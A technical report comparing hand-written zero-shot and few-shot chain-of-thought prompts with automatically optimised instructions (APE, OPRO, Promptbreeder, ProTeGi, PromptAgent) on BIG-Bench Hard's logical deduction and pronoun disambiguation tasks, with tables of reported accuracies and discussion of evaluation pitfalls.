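# Zero-shot instructions versus few-shot chain-of-thought prompts on logical deduction and disambiguation tasks

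## The prompts and the tasks being compared

People use a large language model by giving it text to continue, called the prompt. A prompt can describe a task in words, show the model some solved questions of the same kind, or do both. In 2022 researchers found that either kind of prompt works far better on many reasoning problems if it leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Other researchers then built programs that search for better-worded instructions, and reported that these instructions beat prompts written by people. Much of their evidence comes from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 kinds of question on which the language models of 2022 did worse than the average person. This report compares two of the 23, logical deduction, which consists of ordering puzzles, and disambiguation, which consists of sentences where it may be unclear what a pronoun refers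 to.

### Four kinds of prompt

The basic prompts differ in two ways. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved questions, called worked examples, before the new question, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. Either kind can elicit just an answer or a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The table shows the four combinations on one small puzzle.

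| Prompt type | Text that the model has to continue |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | Nora, Omar and Pia ran a race. Omar finished ahead of Pia. Nora finished last. Who won? The answer is |
| Few-shot, direct answer | A shelf holds salt, sugar and rice. The salt is to the left of the sugar. The rice is leftmost. Which is rightmost? The answer is sugar. Nora, Omar and Pia ran a race. Omar finished ahead of Pia. Nora finished last. Who won? |
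| Zero-shot, chain of thought | Nora, Omar and Pia ran a race. Omar finished ahead of Pia. Nora finished last. Who won? Let's think step by step. |
| Few-shot, chain of thought | A shelf holds salt, sugar and rice. The salt is to the left of the sugar. The rice is leftmost. Which is rightmost? The rice is leftmost, so salt and sugar fill the other two places. The salt is to the left of the sugar, so the order is rice, salt, sugar. The answer is sugar. Nora, Omar and Pia ran a race. Omar finished ahead of Pia. Nora finished last. Who won? |

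After either direct prompt, a model typically writes a name and stops. After either chain-of-thought prompt, it should write something like "Nora finished last, so Omar and Pia took the first two places; Omar was ahead of Pia, so Omar won." The few-shot version also shows the model what the reasoning should look like, how long it should be and how to phrase the final answer. Published few-shot prompts usually contain three to eight worked examples. The table shows only one to save space.

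"Zero-shot" describes only what the model is given when it answers. A prompt counts as zero-shot even if a researcher used many labelled questions to choose its instruction. This convention matters when programs choose the instructions.

### Where the two chain-of-thought prompts came from

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from direct few-shot prompts, which list questions with bare answers, and inserted "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps" between each question and its answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand for arithmetic word problems, without prompt engineering, and used them on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models. Only models of roughly 100 billion parameters gained; smaller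 ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with direct prompts. The gain was also small or negative on problems that take a single step. Two co-authors then independently wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions. Accuracy varied with the writer, though every version beat the direct prompt by a wide margin. A hand-written few-shot prompt is therefore only one of many that people might have written, and another might give a different accuracy.

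The zero-shot version came a few months later. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and put "Let's think step by step" after every question, whatever the task. They compared all four kinds of prompt on two arithmetic benchmarks with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. The few-shot prompts used the eight examples that Wei and colleagues wrote, with and without the reasoning.

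| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot, direct (8 examples) | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot, chain of thought (8 examples) | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Most of the gain comes from having the model write out its reasoning, with or without examples. Hand-written examples add a further gain that depends on how many there are. With two examples instead of eight, the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt scored 41.3 per cent on GSM8K, barely above the instruction alone.

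The wording of the instruction also affected accuracy. Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen sentences by hand on MultiArith, and the nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7 and 78.7 per cent. The highest-scoring sentence, "Let's think step by step", became the standard zero-shot instruction. The paper left open how to create better sentences automatically, a question that search programs took up in the following years.

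The two methods also differ in answer extraction, the rule an evaluation program uses to find the final answer in the model's text. Worked examples end in a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", which the model copies and the program searches for. A bare instruction doesn't supply such a phrase, so Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice, first to get the reasoning and then, with that reasoning and a closing phrase added to the prompt, to get an answer in a readable form. The wording of the closing phrase can change the score substantially. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the direct zero-shot prompt scored 12.7 per cent with one phrase and 54.3 per cent with another. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the lower figure must largely reflect answers in the wrong form.

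More recent instructions also specify the answer format. For logical deduction, *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts its search from a short hand-written instruction taken from an earlier optimiser. The instruction tells the model to think step by step and to put the letter of its chosen option on the last line in a set form. A gain from rewording such an instruction may come from better reasoning or from answers that follow the format more reliably.

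### BIG-Bench Hard

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues assembled BBH in 2022 from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), Suzgun's team removed every task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 questions, no scores from human raters, or answers that could not be marked automatically by multiple choice or exact match. They then removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

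The last filter made BBH hard for models that answered directly, but changing the prompt removed much of the difficulty. In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 three examples per task. The model averaged 55 per cent when the examples contained only answers and 72 per cent when they also included reasoning. The average human rater scored 68 per cent.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that BBH has a random sample of up to 250 questions per task and 6,511 in all. That total is correct only if logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects are counted three times each, because both come in versions with three, five and seven objects. This gives 27 sets of questions, of which 24 have 250 each and the other three have 187, 178 and 146. Some papers therefore report on 23 tasks and others on 27,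 as *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) does. The choice changes the average BBH score, because logical deduction makes up one twenty-third of it under the first count and one ninth under the second.

Random guessing would also give an average score well above zero on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder successor, reports that 8 of BBH's 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another 5 have at most five. It also reports that a typical question is about 700 characters long, so BBH tests short, self-contained problems.

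Suzgun and colleagues also released three hand-written worked examples for each task, each with a question, the reasoning and the answer. These became the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, and in papers on BBH, "few-shot chain of thought" usually refers to these examples or close copies of them. Schaeffer and colleagues found logical errors in the examples for at least three tasks (multi-step arithmetic, navigation and a truth-telling puzzle called Web of Lies), and Suzgun and colleagues accepted the corrections. Neither logical deduction nor disambiguation is among the three. Schaeffer and colleagues also reprint an example, for a task on true-or-false expressions, whose reasoning opens with "Let's think step by step". A few-shot prompt in that style already contains the best-known zero-shot instruction, so comparing the two partly tests whether the examples add anything to that instruction.

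BBH stayed in wide use until about 2025. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that had scored 4,576 open models on BBH and five other benchmarks, stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its maintainers considered the benchmarks obsolete for newer models.

### Logical deduction

Each logical deduction question describes three, five or seven objects in a fixed order, gives clues about their positions, and offers as many options as there are objects, exactly one of which is true. Random guessing scores 33 per cent on the three-object questions, 20 on the five-object ones and 14 on the seven-object ones. Some authors, including Kearns, pool all 750 questions into one figure. Kearns lists the pooled task with seven options, but guessing would score about 22.5 per cent on the pool, the average of the three rates.

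The share of questions a model solves at a given accuracy depends on the number of answer options. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest among *k* options. Its expected accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. An accuracy of 60 per cent implies that the model solves 40 per cent of the three-object questions (*k* = 3), but 53 per cent of the seven-object ones (*k* = 7). The same gain in accuracy implies a larger gain in the share solved on the three-object version than on the seven-object one.

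One BBH item concerns three books on a shelf, one red, one gray and one white. According to the clues, the white book is to the left of the gray one, and the red book is second from the left. The answer options differ in which book is leftmost. Since the red book is in the middle and the white book is left of the gray one, the white book is leftmost, and the answer is (C).

This item is also one of the hand-written worked examples printed in full in *Direct Behavior Optimization* (2025), a paper on prompting small models. The solution writes a row with gaps, "? white ? gray ?", and then puts the red book in the gap between the other two, rather than listing all six possible orders. Each new clue only has to be combined with the last line written. Seven objects have 5,040 possible orders, too many for a reader to go through, but the row with gaps still works. However, all three printed examples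 have three objects, so anyone who uses them on the longer puzzles relies on the model to extend the method.

Some of the worked examples in the few-shot prompts are also test questions. The first logical deduction example, about three golfers, is the first logical deduction question in the copy of the data that the OpenLLM Leaderboard used, and the first disambiguation example is also the first question in the disambiguation set. Unless the evaluator removes these questions, a few-shot prompt contains the answers to some of the questions it is scored on. Even if all three examples were in a set of 250 questions, they could add at most 1.2 percentage points to the score.

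### Disambiguation

A disambiguation question contains a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. The model has to choose between the first person, the second person and "ambiguous". There are 250 questions, and random guessing would get about 33 per cent right.

Two of the three hand-written worked examples have clear pronouns, and one has an ambiguous pronoun. The reasoning in all three is to put each person in the pronoun's place, ask whether the sentence makes sense, and answer "ambiguous" if both versions do. "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off" counts as clear, because if "they" meant the counselor, the chief would be telling the counselor something the counselor already knew. "Bailey will plan to meet the director at his office" counts as ambiguous, because people arrange meetings at their own offices and at other people's.

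The routine can produce a wrong answer even when the model follows it faithfully. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (2024) records a model's answer to a sentence about an undergraduate who "applied to work with the scientist because he needed a lab assistant". The model tried both readings, judged both possible and answered "ambiguous". The undergraduate could be the one who needed an assistant, but most readers would say it was the scientist. The answer key is based on the natural reading, while the routine only has the model check which readings are possible.

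### Why the two tasks may respond differently to prompting

Solving an ordering puzzle takes a chain of inferences, each based on the clues and the earlier steps. If the model writes the steps down, it doesn't have to do the whole deduction at once. Almost any prompt that makes the model write down the order, whether a sentence or a set of examples, could provide most of that benefit.

Answering a pronoun question takes a judgement about usage, with few steps to write out. The model lacks information about where the test's makers drew the line between an unlikely reading and an ambiguous sentence. Worked examples can show where that line falls, though three show it only roughly. A prompt writer can try to state it in an instruction, and a program that uses labelled questions to search for instructions may happen to find a wording that fits the answer key.

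This is a hypothesis, but some evidence is consistent with it. *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation* (2024) classifies the BBH tasks by the ability they require, with logical deduction under logic and disambiguation under common sense. Schaeffer and colleagues found that worked examples with reasoning gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, large gains on the algorithmic tasks in BBH and mediocre gains or losses on the language tasks. Kojima and colleagues saw something similar on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. On tracking shuffled objects, a task closely related to the ordering puzzle, the same sentence raised accuracy from 31.3 to 52.4 per cent. These results compare reasoning with direct answers, so they don't show whether instructions or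 worked examples are the better way to get the reasoning.

### Two things called a human prompt

Papers on automatic search often report that an optimised instruction beats "human prompts". The phrase can mean a hand-written instruction, most often "Let's think step by step", which is the same for every task and was chosen after a few trials. It can also mean hand-written worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, of which BBH has three for each task. In the early experiments the worked examples usually scored higher, by 14 points on MultiArith. An optimised instruction that scored 85 per cent there would beat the hand-written instruction by 6 points and lose to the eight worked examples by 8. A paper that reported only the first comparison could still truthfully say that it had beaten a human prompt.

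## How a program searches for a better instruction

Kojima and colleagues chose "Let's think step by step" after comparing sixteen sentences on the same arithmetic problems. A prompt optimiser automates this comparison. A language model writes candidate instructions, and a program tests each one on questions with known answers. Most optimisers then repeat the cycle, using the scores or mistakes from one round to guide the next. Optimisers differ mainly in what the model reads before it writes a new instruction.

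### The search as an optimisation problem

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, give a formula that covers all the methods described below. In slightly simplified form it reads:

best prompt = arg max over *P* in *S* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ *g*(*f*(*P*, *x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *P* is a candidate prompt and *S* is the set of prompts the search may consider. The labelled questions are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and their correct answers are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The scorer model is the model whose accuracy matters, and *f*(*P*, *x*ᵢ) is the text it writes when given prompt *P* and question *x*ᵢ. The function *g* compares that text with the correct answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average of these results is the accuracy on the labelled questions, and "arg max" selects the prompt with the highest accuracy. In an instruction search, only the instruction part of *P* varies.

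A program searches for a better instruction by trying prompts and counting the right answers each one produces. It can't try every possible instruction, and it usually can't calculate which word to change because it reaches the model through a commercial interface that returns only text.

A prompt that scores high on this formula may still do poorly on questions the search has never tried, and those are the ones users care about. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the target as the expected score over the whole population of questions from which the labelled ones come. A search can only estimate that score from its sample, and it may pick an instruction that happens to suit those particular questions. The generalisation gap is the difference between a prompt's accuracy on the questions used to choose it and its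 accuracy on held-out questions.

### APE: guessing the instruction from examples

Zhou and colleagues' program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), needs no starting instruction. It works as follows:

1. The program shows a language model a few labelled questions with their answers, five in the main experiments, and asks what instruction could have produced those answers. Repeating the request gives a pool of candidates, 50 by default.
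2. It puts each candidate in front of a random subset of the labelled questions and records how many the scorer model gets right.
3. It drops the weakest candidates and tests the rest on fresh questions, so that most of the computation goes to promising instructions.
4. Optionally, it asks a model to paraphrase the survivors and returns to step 2 with the paraphrases.
5. It returns the instruction with the highest score.

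The paraphrasing in step 4 added little. The average quality of the pool rose for about three rounds and then levelled off, while the best instruction tended to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore left the step out by default, so standard APE generates candidates once and then selects among them. Increasing the pool from 4 to 128 candidates mattered more. Test accuracy rose with diminishing returns, and matched that of human-written instructions at 64 candidates.

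They also used APE to look for a better version of "Let's think step by step". They collected reasoning that text-davinci-002 had written after that sentence, removed every solution with a wrong answer, and searched for a sentence beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining solutions most probable. The best sentence they found was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." It raised accuracy from 78.7 to 82.0 per cent on MultiArith and from 40.7 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K. With the same model, the eight hand-written worked examples still scored higher on both.

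### OPRO: showing the model its past attempts

APE's proposing model never finds out how its earlier suggestions scored. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, supplied that information in a method called Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO). At every step the program assembles a meta-prompt, which is a prompt that asks a model to write another prompt. It contains three things:

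- the best 20 instructions so far, each with its accuracy on the training questions, sorted from worst to best;
- three training questions with their answers, and a marker showing where the new instruction will go;
- a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

The program sends this meta-prompt eight times, with some randomness in the model's output, to get eight candidates. The scorer model answers every training question with each candidate, and the program adds the new instructions and their scores to the list. By default, the program runs for 200 steps. The meta-prompt contains no explanation of why one instruction did better than another, so the model has to infer a pattern from the list.

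On BBH, Yang and colleagues used 20 per cent of each task's questions for the search and the rest for testing. A task with 250 questions has 50 for the search and 200 for testing. A full run tries up to 1,600 instructions, so it needs up to 80,000 answers from the scorer model for one task.

They also varied the parts of the meta-prompt. Sorting the instructions from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order, perhaps because the proposing model imitates the instructions nearest the end. Removing either the scores or the three example questions made the search less effective.

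In one of their searches on GSM8K, PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), scored the candidate instructions, and an instruction-tuned version of the same model proposed them. The search used a fixed sample of about 260 training questions.

| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
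| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

The first six steps gained almost 18 points, and the next hundred gained 2, or about five training questions. The extra steps still helped on the 1,319 test questions, where "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3 per cent and the later "deep breath" instruction scored 80.2.

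The repeated feedback also mattered. When Yang and colleagues asked the same model for 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting sentence, which scored 60.8 per cent on the test questions.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in accuracy

The instructions in the table contain no advice about arithmetic that a person would find helpful, yet their scores differ by as much as 20 points. Yang and colleagues also found large differences when they compared sentences with similar meanings on the GSM8K test set, again with PaLM 2-L as the scorer. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8 per cent, and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5. Combining the two as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." lowered the score to 49.4. Chance alone would typically move a score on a test of this size by only one or two points.

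A search can therefore beat a hand-written instruction by trying many wordings, without finding better advice. The margin also depends on which hand-written instruction is used for comparison. An optimised instruction that scored 75 per cent would beat "Let's think step by step." by 3 points and its near-paraphrase by 26.

A wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. The sentence that APE found with text-davinci-002 scored 58.8 per cent with PaLM 2-L, 13 points below the sentence it had outscored with text-davinci-002. With text-bison, an instruction-tuned Google model, it scored higher again, 65.6 per cent to 64.4.

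The models also differ in how sensitive they are to the instruction. Yang and colleagues tested both models with three hand-written or previously published instructions and with no instruction. Accuracy ranged from 34.0 to 71.8 per cent with PaLM 2-L, but only from 56.8 to 65.6 per cent with text-bison. The position of the instruction may explain some of this difference. The program placed it at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L, so that the model continued directly from its words, and before the question for text-bison.

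### Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions and the rewriting rules

After a few rounds of paraphrasing, APE's best instruction stopped improving. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) attributed such stalls partly to a loss of variety among the candidates, and designed *Promptbreeder*, an evolutionary search, to maintain that variety. It keeps a population of 50 members. Each member usually holds two task-prompts, which the program applies one after the other to produce an answer, and one mutation-prompt, an instruction for rewriting instructions. One of the simpler mutation-prompts is "Make a variant of the prompt." Others have the model explain the instruction to a child or add a surprising twist.

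The search has four steps:

1. The program joins a short description of the task to a randomly chosen mutation-prompt and a randomly chosen "thinking style", such as advice to break the problem into parts. A language model turns the result into a first task-prompt. The program repeats this until the population is complete.
2. It pairs the members at random and scores each on 100 questions drawn from the training set.
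3. In each pair, it overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. It chooses the kind of alteration at random from nine types.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 20 to 30 generations.

In the basic alteration, *P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*), the program joins the mutation-prompt *M* to the task-prompt *P*, and the model's output becomes the new task-prompt *P*′. The mutation-prompts can also change, by *M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*), where *H* is a fixed request to summarise and improve an instruction. A mutation-prompt that produces good task-prompts survives along with them, so the search also selects for better ways of rewriting. In other alterations, the model extends a list of existing prompts or guesses the instruction behind a correct solution, much as in APE.

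Fernando and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues about how much a model can learn from scores. In early trials by Fernando's group, the model didn't seem to understand the scores and copied existing prompts, so the group left the scores out. One of the group's types of alteration lists the prompts from worst to best but tells the model they run from best to worst, because this produced more varied suggestions. Yang and colleagues' method, OPRO, did better with scores than without them. The two groups used different meta-prompts, which may explain the disagreement.

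With PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, Promptbreeder's best zero-shot prompt scored 83.9 per cent, against 80.2 for OPRO. That prompt was essentially the single word "SOLUTION", another unexpected winner. When Fernando and colleagues removed the parts of the program that revise its own methods, accuracy fell under nearly all conditions. Rewording the task description in step 1, before any evolution, contributed most.

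### Learning from mistakes: ProTeGi and PromptAgent

A person who improves a prompt usually looks at the questions the model got wrong and changes the wording to prevent those mistakes. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) automated this in a program called ProTeGi, described in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. The program runs the current prompt on a batch of labelled questions and collects the errors in groups of four. For each group, it asks a model for four reasons why the prompt could have led to these mistakes. For each reason, it then asks for a revised prompt that fixes the problem, and adds two paraphrases of every revision. It keeps the four best prompts for the next step and runs for six steps.

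Testing every candidate prompt on every question would take a lot of computation, so ProTeGi uses early scores to decide which prompts to test further. In one version, the next questions go to the prompt with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(log *t* / *N*). Here *Q* is the prompt's average score so far, *N* is the number of questions it has had, *t* is the round number and *c* is a constant set to 2.0. The second term is large for prompts that have had few questions, so the program doesn't drop a candidate after a few unlucky answers.

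Pryzant and colleagues give an example from hate-speech detection. The starting prompt asked only whether a text was hate speech. The model wrongly flagged an angry, sarcastic comment that suggested a court didn't value Muslim lives. The critic wrote that the prompt assumed hate speech was always explicit and direct. The revised prompt asked whether the text contained language that targets a group because of religion, gender or other personal characteristics. This is a better definition, but it doesn't address the criticism, which was about sarcasm. Pryzant and colleagues noticed this and concluded that the model had drawn on its own knowledge of the concept instead of the feedback.

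Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PromptAgent*, used the same kind of criticism but organised the search as a tree. Each node is a version of the prompt, and each branch is a piece of feedback that leads to a new version. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from game-playing programs, and repeats four operations:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the original prompt, it follows the most promising branches, using a formula of the same form as ProTeGi's to balance high scores against little-explored options.
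2. **Expansion.** It collects errors made with the prompt it has reached and generates several revisions.
3. **Simulation.** It keeps revising the best of these until the path reaches a maximum length.
4. **Back-propagation.** It uses the scores along the path to update its estimate of every branch on the way.

After 12 iterations the program returns the best prompt on the best path. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and GPT-4 wrote the feedback and the revisions. The tree lets the search return to an earlier version if a series of revisions doesn't improve the prompt, which ProTeGi can do only while that version is among the four prompts it keeps. On five tasks, the tree search averaged 75.4 per cent, compared with about 70 for two simpler searches that used the same feedback and tried a similar number of prompts. These experiments did not include logical deduction or disambiguation.

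Both programs assume that a model can learn from specific mistakes. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by running error-driven searches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions and two BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks. In some runs, the critic was given wrong answers in place of the correct ones. This should have lowered accuracy if the search learned from its mistakes, but accuracy didn't fall significantly. Melcer and colleagues think that most gains come from general instructions, such as to write out the reasoning, follow the answer format or avoid answering "unknown".

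Their evidence is strongest for the searches that accepted every revision without testing it, which they ran 30 times each. They ran the searches with a selection step only five times each, too few to detect moderate effects. Feedback did sometimes help. On Web of Lies, removing the correct answers lowered accuracy when the search had no selection step, and error-driven searches often beat a plain request to improve the prompt.

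OPRO's results are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues got similar results whether they filled the meta-prompt with questions the model had got wrong or with random ones. This is discouraging for disambiguation, because a search that mainly finds general advice may never find how the answer key separates ambiguous sentences from clear ones.

General advice has less to fix in recent models. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, ran four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before it answers, without being asked). They found no statistically significant gain, but their basic tests had only 20 held-out questions each. On gpt-6, the error-driven optimiser GEPA produced a gain, partly because it had reconstructed the scoring program's rules in the rewritten prompt.

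### Zero-shot only at test time

All five methods need labelled questions to score candidate instructions, and most also use them to write new candidates. OPRO typically uses 50 labelled questions to choose its zero-shot instruction for a BBH task. On GSM8K, Promptbreeder could use all 7,473 training questions.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such results zero-shot. Wang and colleagues call PromptAgent's results zero-shot because the final prompt contains no training questions. Wan and colleagues argue that methods which need a labelled set are by definition not zero-shot. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues tuned instructions on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and similarly warned that the results were not "true few-shot learning".

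The final prompt can still contain examples. In Pryzant and colleagues' main experiments, ProTeGi kept two fixed examples in the prompt and rewrote the rest. OPRO's proposing model sometimes writes solved examples into the instruction. For a BBH task about humorous changes to film and band names, one of its instructions listed three solved examples, including "The Polite" for The Police.

Choosing an instruction by its training score also inflates that score. On BBH, OPRO's training accuracies were often 5 to 20 points above its test accuracies. Yang and colleagues still didn't set aside a validation set for choosing the final instruction. In trials with such a set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy, so they expected the best training score to identify a good instruction even if the score was too high. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language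 Models* (2026) divides the data more strictly, using half of its 100 to 300 labelled examples to find failures, the other half to choose among revised prompts, and a separate test set for the final measurement.

An optimised instruction and a hand-written few-shot prompt draw on different amounts and kinds of data. The standard few-shot prompt for a BBH task uses three labelled questions, each with reasoning written out by hand. OPRO uses about 50 questions per task and needs only their answers. If the optimised instruction scores higher, its advantage may come from its wording or from the extra questions used to find it.

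## Search results on logical deduction and disambiguation

Yang and colleagues ran OPRO separately on each of the 23 BBH tasks, so they report an optimised instruction and its accuracy for both logical deduction and disambiguation. They compared these instructions with three zero-shot baselines. Two are general sentences from earlier work, "Let's think step by step." and the sentence that APE found by searching on arithmetic problems. The third is an empty prompt, which gives the model only the question. The empty prompt is the most important baseline, because an instruction that scores below it lowers accuracy, even if it beats other instructions by a wide margin.

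### OPRO with two Google models

For logical deduction, Yang and colleagues used only the seven-object puzzles, where guessing gives 14 per cent accuracy. Each search started from an empty prompt, and an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L proposed the instructions. The scorer models were PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning and the instruction-tuned text-bison. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 200 test questions.

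| Scorer model | Task | Optimised instruction | "Let's think step by step." | APE's sentence | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | Logical deduction | 57.0 | 37.0 | 30.5 | 45.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | Disambiguation | 69.0 | 52.5 | 47.0 | 57.5 |
| text-bison | Logical deduction | 53.5 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| text-bison | Disambiguation | 73.0 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 68.5 |

With PaLM 2-L, the optimised instruction beat the empty prompt by 11.5 points on both tasks. It beat "Let's think step by step." by more, 20 points on deduction and 16.5 on disambiguation, because that instruction scored lower than the empty prompt. APE's instruction scored lower than both of those prompts.

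This is odd for the ordering puzzles, where writing out the steps ought to help. The same sentence raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 23.5 to 61.5 per cent. The drop on ordering puzzles could come from faulty reasoning or from answers in a form that the scoring program misread.

With text-bison, the four prompts for deduction scored between 53.5 and 58.0 per cent, a range of nine questions out of 200, and the optimised instruction came last. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. On disambiguation, the optimised instruction beat the empty prompt by 4.5 points, also nine questions. The two general sentences scored far below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring program failed to parse most of the answers.

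The abstract of the OPRO paper reports that optimised prompts beat human-designed ones "by up to 50%" on BBH. The human-designed prompts in that comparison are general instructions, not worked examples. Even among zero-shot prompts, the margin depends heavily on the baseline. The largest lead over "Let's think step by step." in 46 comparisons is 67 points, on disambiguation with text-bison, but the lead over the empty prompt on that task is 4.5 points. On word sorting with PaLM 2-L, the lead is 50 points over "Let's think step by step." and 32 over the empty prompt.

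The training scores would have exaggerated the gains further. On the 50 questions used for the search, PaLM 2-L's winning instructions beat the empty prompt by 28 points on deduction and 26 on disambiguation, more than twice the gains on the test questions. With text-bison on deduction, the search found an instruction that gained 8 points (four questions) on the training questions but lost 3 points on the test questions. Some of the accuracies that Yang and colleagues highlight in their main text combine the training and test questions, which would raise PaLM 2-L's deduction score from 57.0 to 60.4 per cent.

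### The wording of the winning instructions

The best instruction for disambiguation with PaLM 2-L was "Identifying Antecedents of Pronouns: A Comprehensive Guide". This is only a title and gives no advice on when to call a pronoun ambiguous. It came at the start of the answer, so the model had to continue from a heading. The heading may have helped because text that follows such titles tends to be careful and explanatory, but the experiment can't confirm that.

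For deduction, the winning instruction with PaLM 2-L introduces the task as a test of deductive reasoning, describes the puzzles, and tells the model to choose the option consistent with the statements. It gives no method for keeping track of positions, such as writing a row with gaps. The winning instruction with text-bison has almost the same content, describing paragraphs about objects in a fixed order and telling the model to read carefully and choose the correct option. PaLM 2-L gained 11.5 points with its instruction, while text-bison lost 3.

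Instruction tuning is a plausible explanation. A model without it has learned only to continue text and may need a cue that the text is a problem to solve carefully. An instruction-tuned model already treats the text as a request, so a task description adds little beyond what the question makes obvious.

The disambiguation instruction for text-bison is the only one of the four that includes a rule for deciding. It defines pronouns and antecedents (the nouns that pronouns stand for), then gives the rule: "If there are two or more possible nouns, then the antecedent is ambiguous." Taken literally, this would make nearly every question in the set ambiguous, since each sentence mentions two people. The next sentence softens the rule by telling the model to use the context. Although the search had 50 labelled questions to work from, the instruction doesn't explain when the answer key counts a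 pronoun as ambiguous.

### Repeating the searches

A single search could succeed or fail by luck. Yang and colleagues also ran searches in which gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, proposed the instructions. They varied the starting prompt with PaLM 2-L and the position of the instruction with text-bison. The table compares these results with those of the first searches and the empty prompt, again as percentages of test questions.

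| Scorer model | Proposing model | Starting prompt and position | Logical deduction | Disambiguation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | PaLM 2-L (instruction-tuned) | Empty; start of answer | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | gpt-3.5-turbo | Empty; start of answer | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | gpt-3.5-turbo | "Let's solve the problem."; start of answer | 53.0 | 68.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | None | Empty prompt, no search | 45.5 | 57.5 |
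| text-bison | PaLM 2-L (instruction-tuned) | Empty; before question | 53.5 | 73.0 |
| text-bison | gpt-3.5-turbo | Empty; before question | 57.5 | 75.5 |
| text-bison | gpt-3.5-turbo | Empty; after question | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| text-bison | None | Empty prompt, no search | 56.5 | 68.5 |

The repeats support the first results. With PaLM 2-L, all three searches beat the empty prompt on both tasks, by 7.5 to 11.5 points on deduction and 10.5 to 16.5 on disambiguation. With text-bison, all three beat it by 3 to 7 points on disambiguation, but on deduction one scored a point higher and the other two scored lower. The searches probably used the same test questions, so any peculiarity of those questions would have affected them all.

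The two models that proposed instructions wrote very differently. For deduction with PaLM 2-L, gpt-3.5-turbo produced a single long sentence about "meticulous analysis" that ends "with utmost precision and confidence". This instruction scored within half a point of the plain description that the tuned PaLM 2-L wrote. For disambiguation, gpt-3.5-turbo's instructions were closer to what a person might write. One told text-bison to find the precise antecedent and choose the correct option, or to state that the pronoun is ambiguous. It scored 75.5 per cent, the highest disambiguation score in these experiments.

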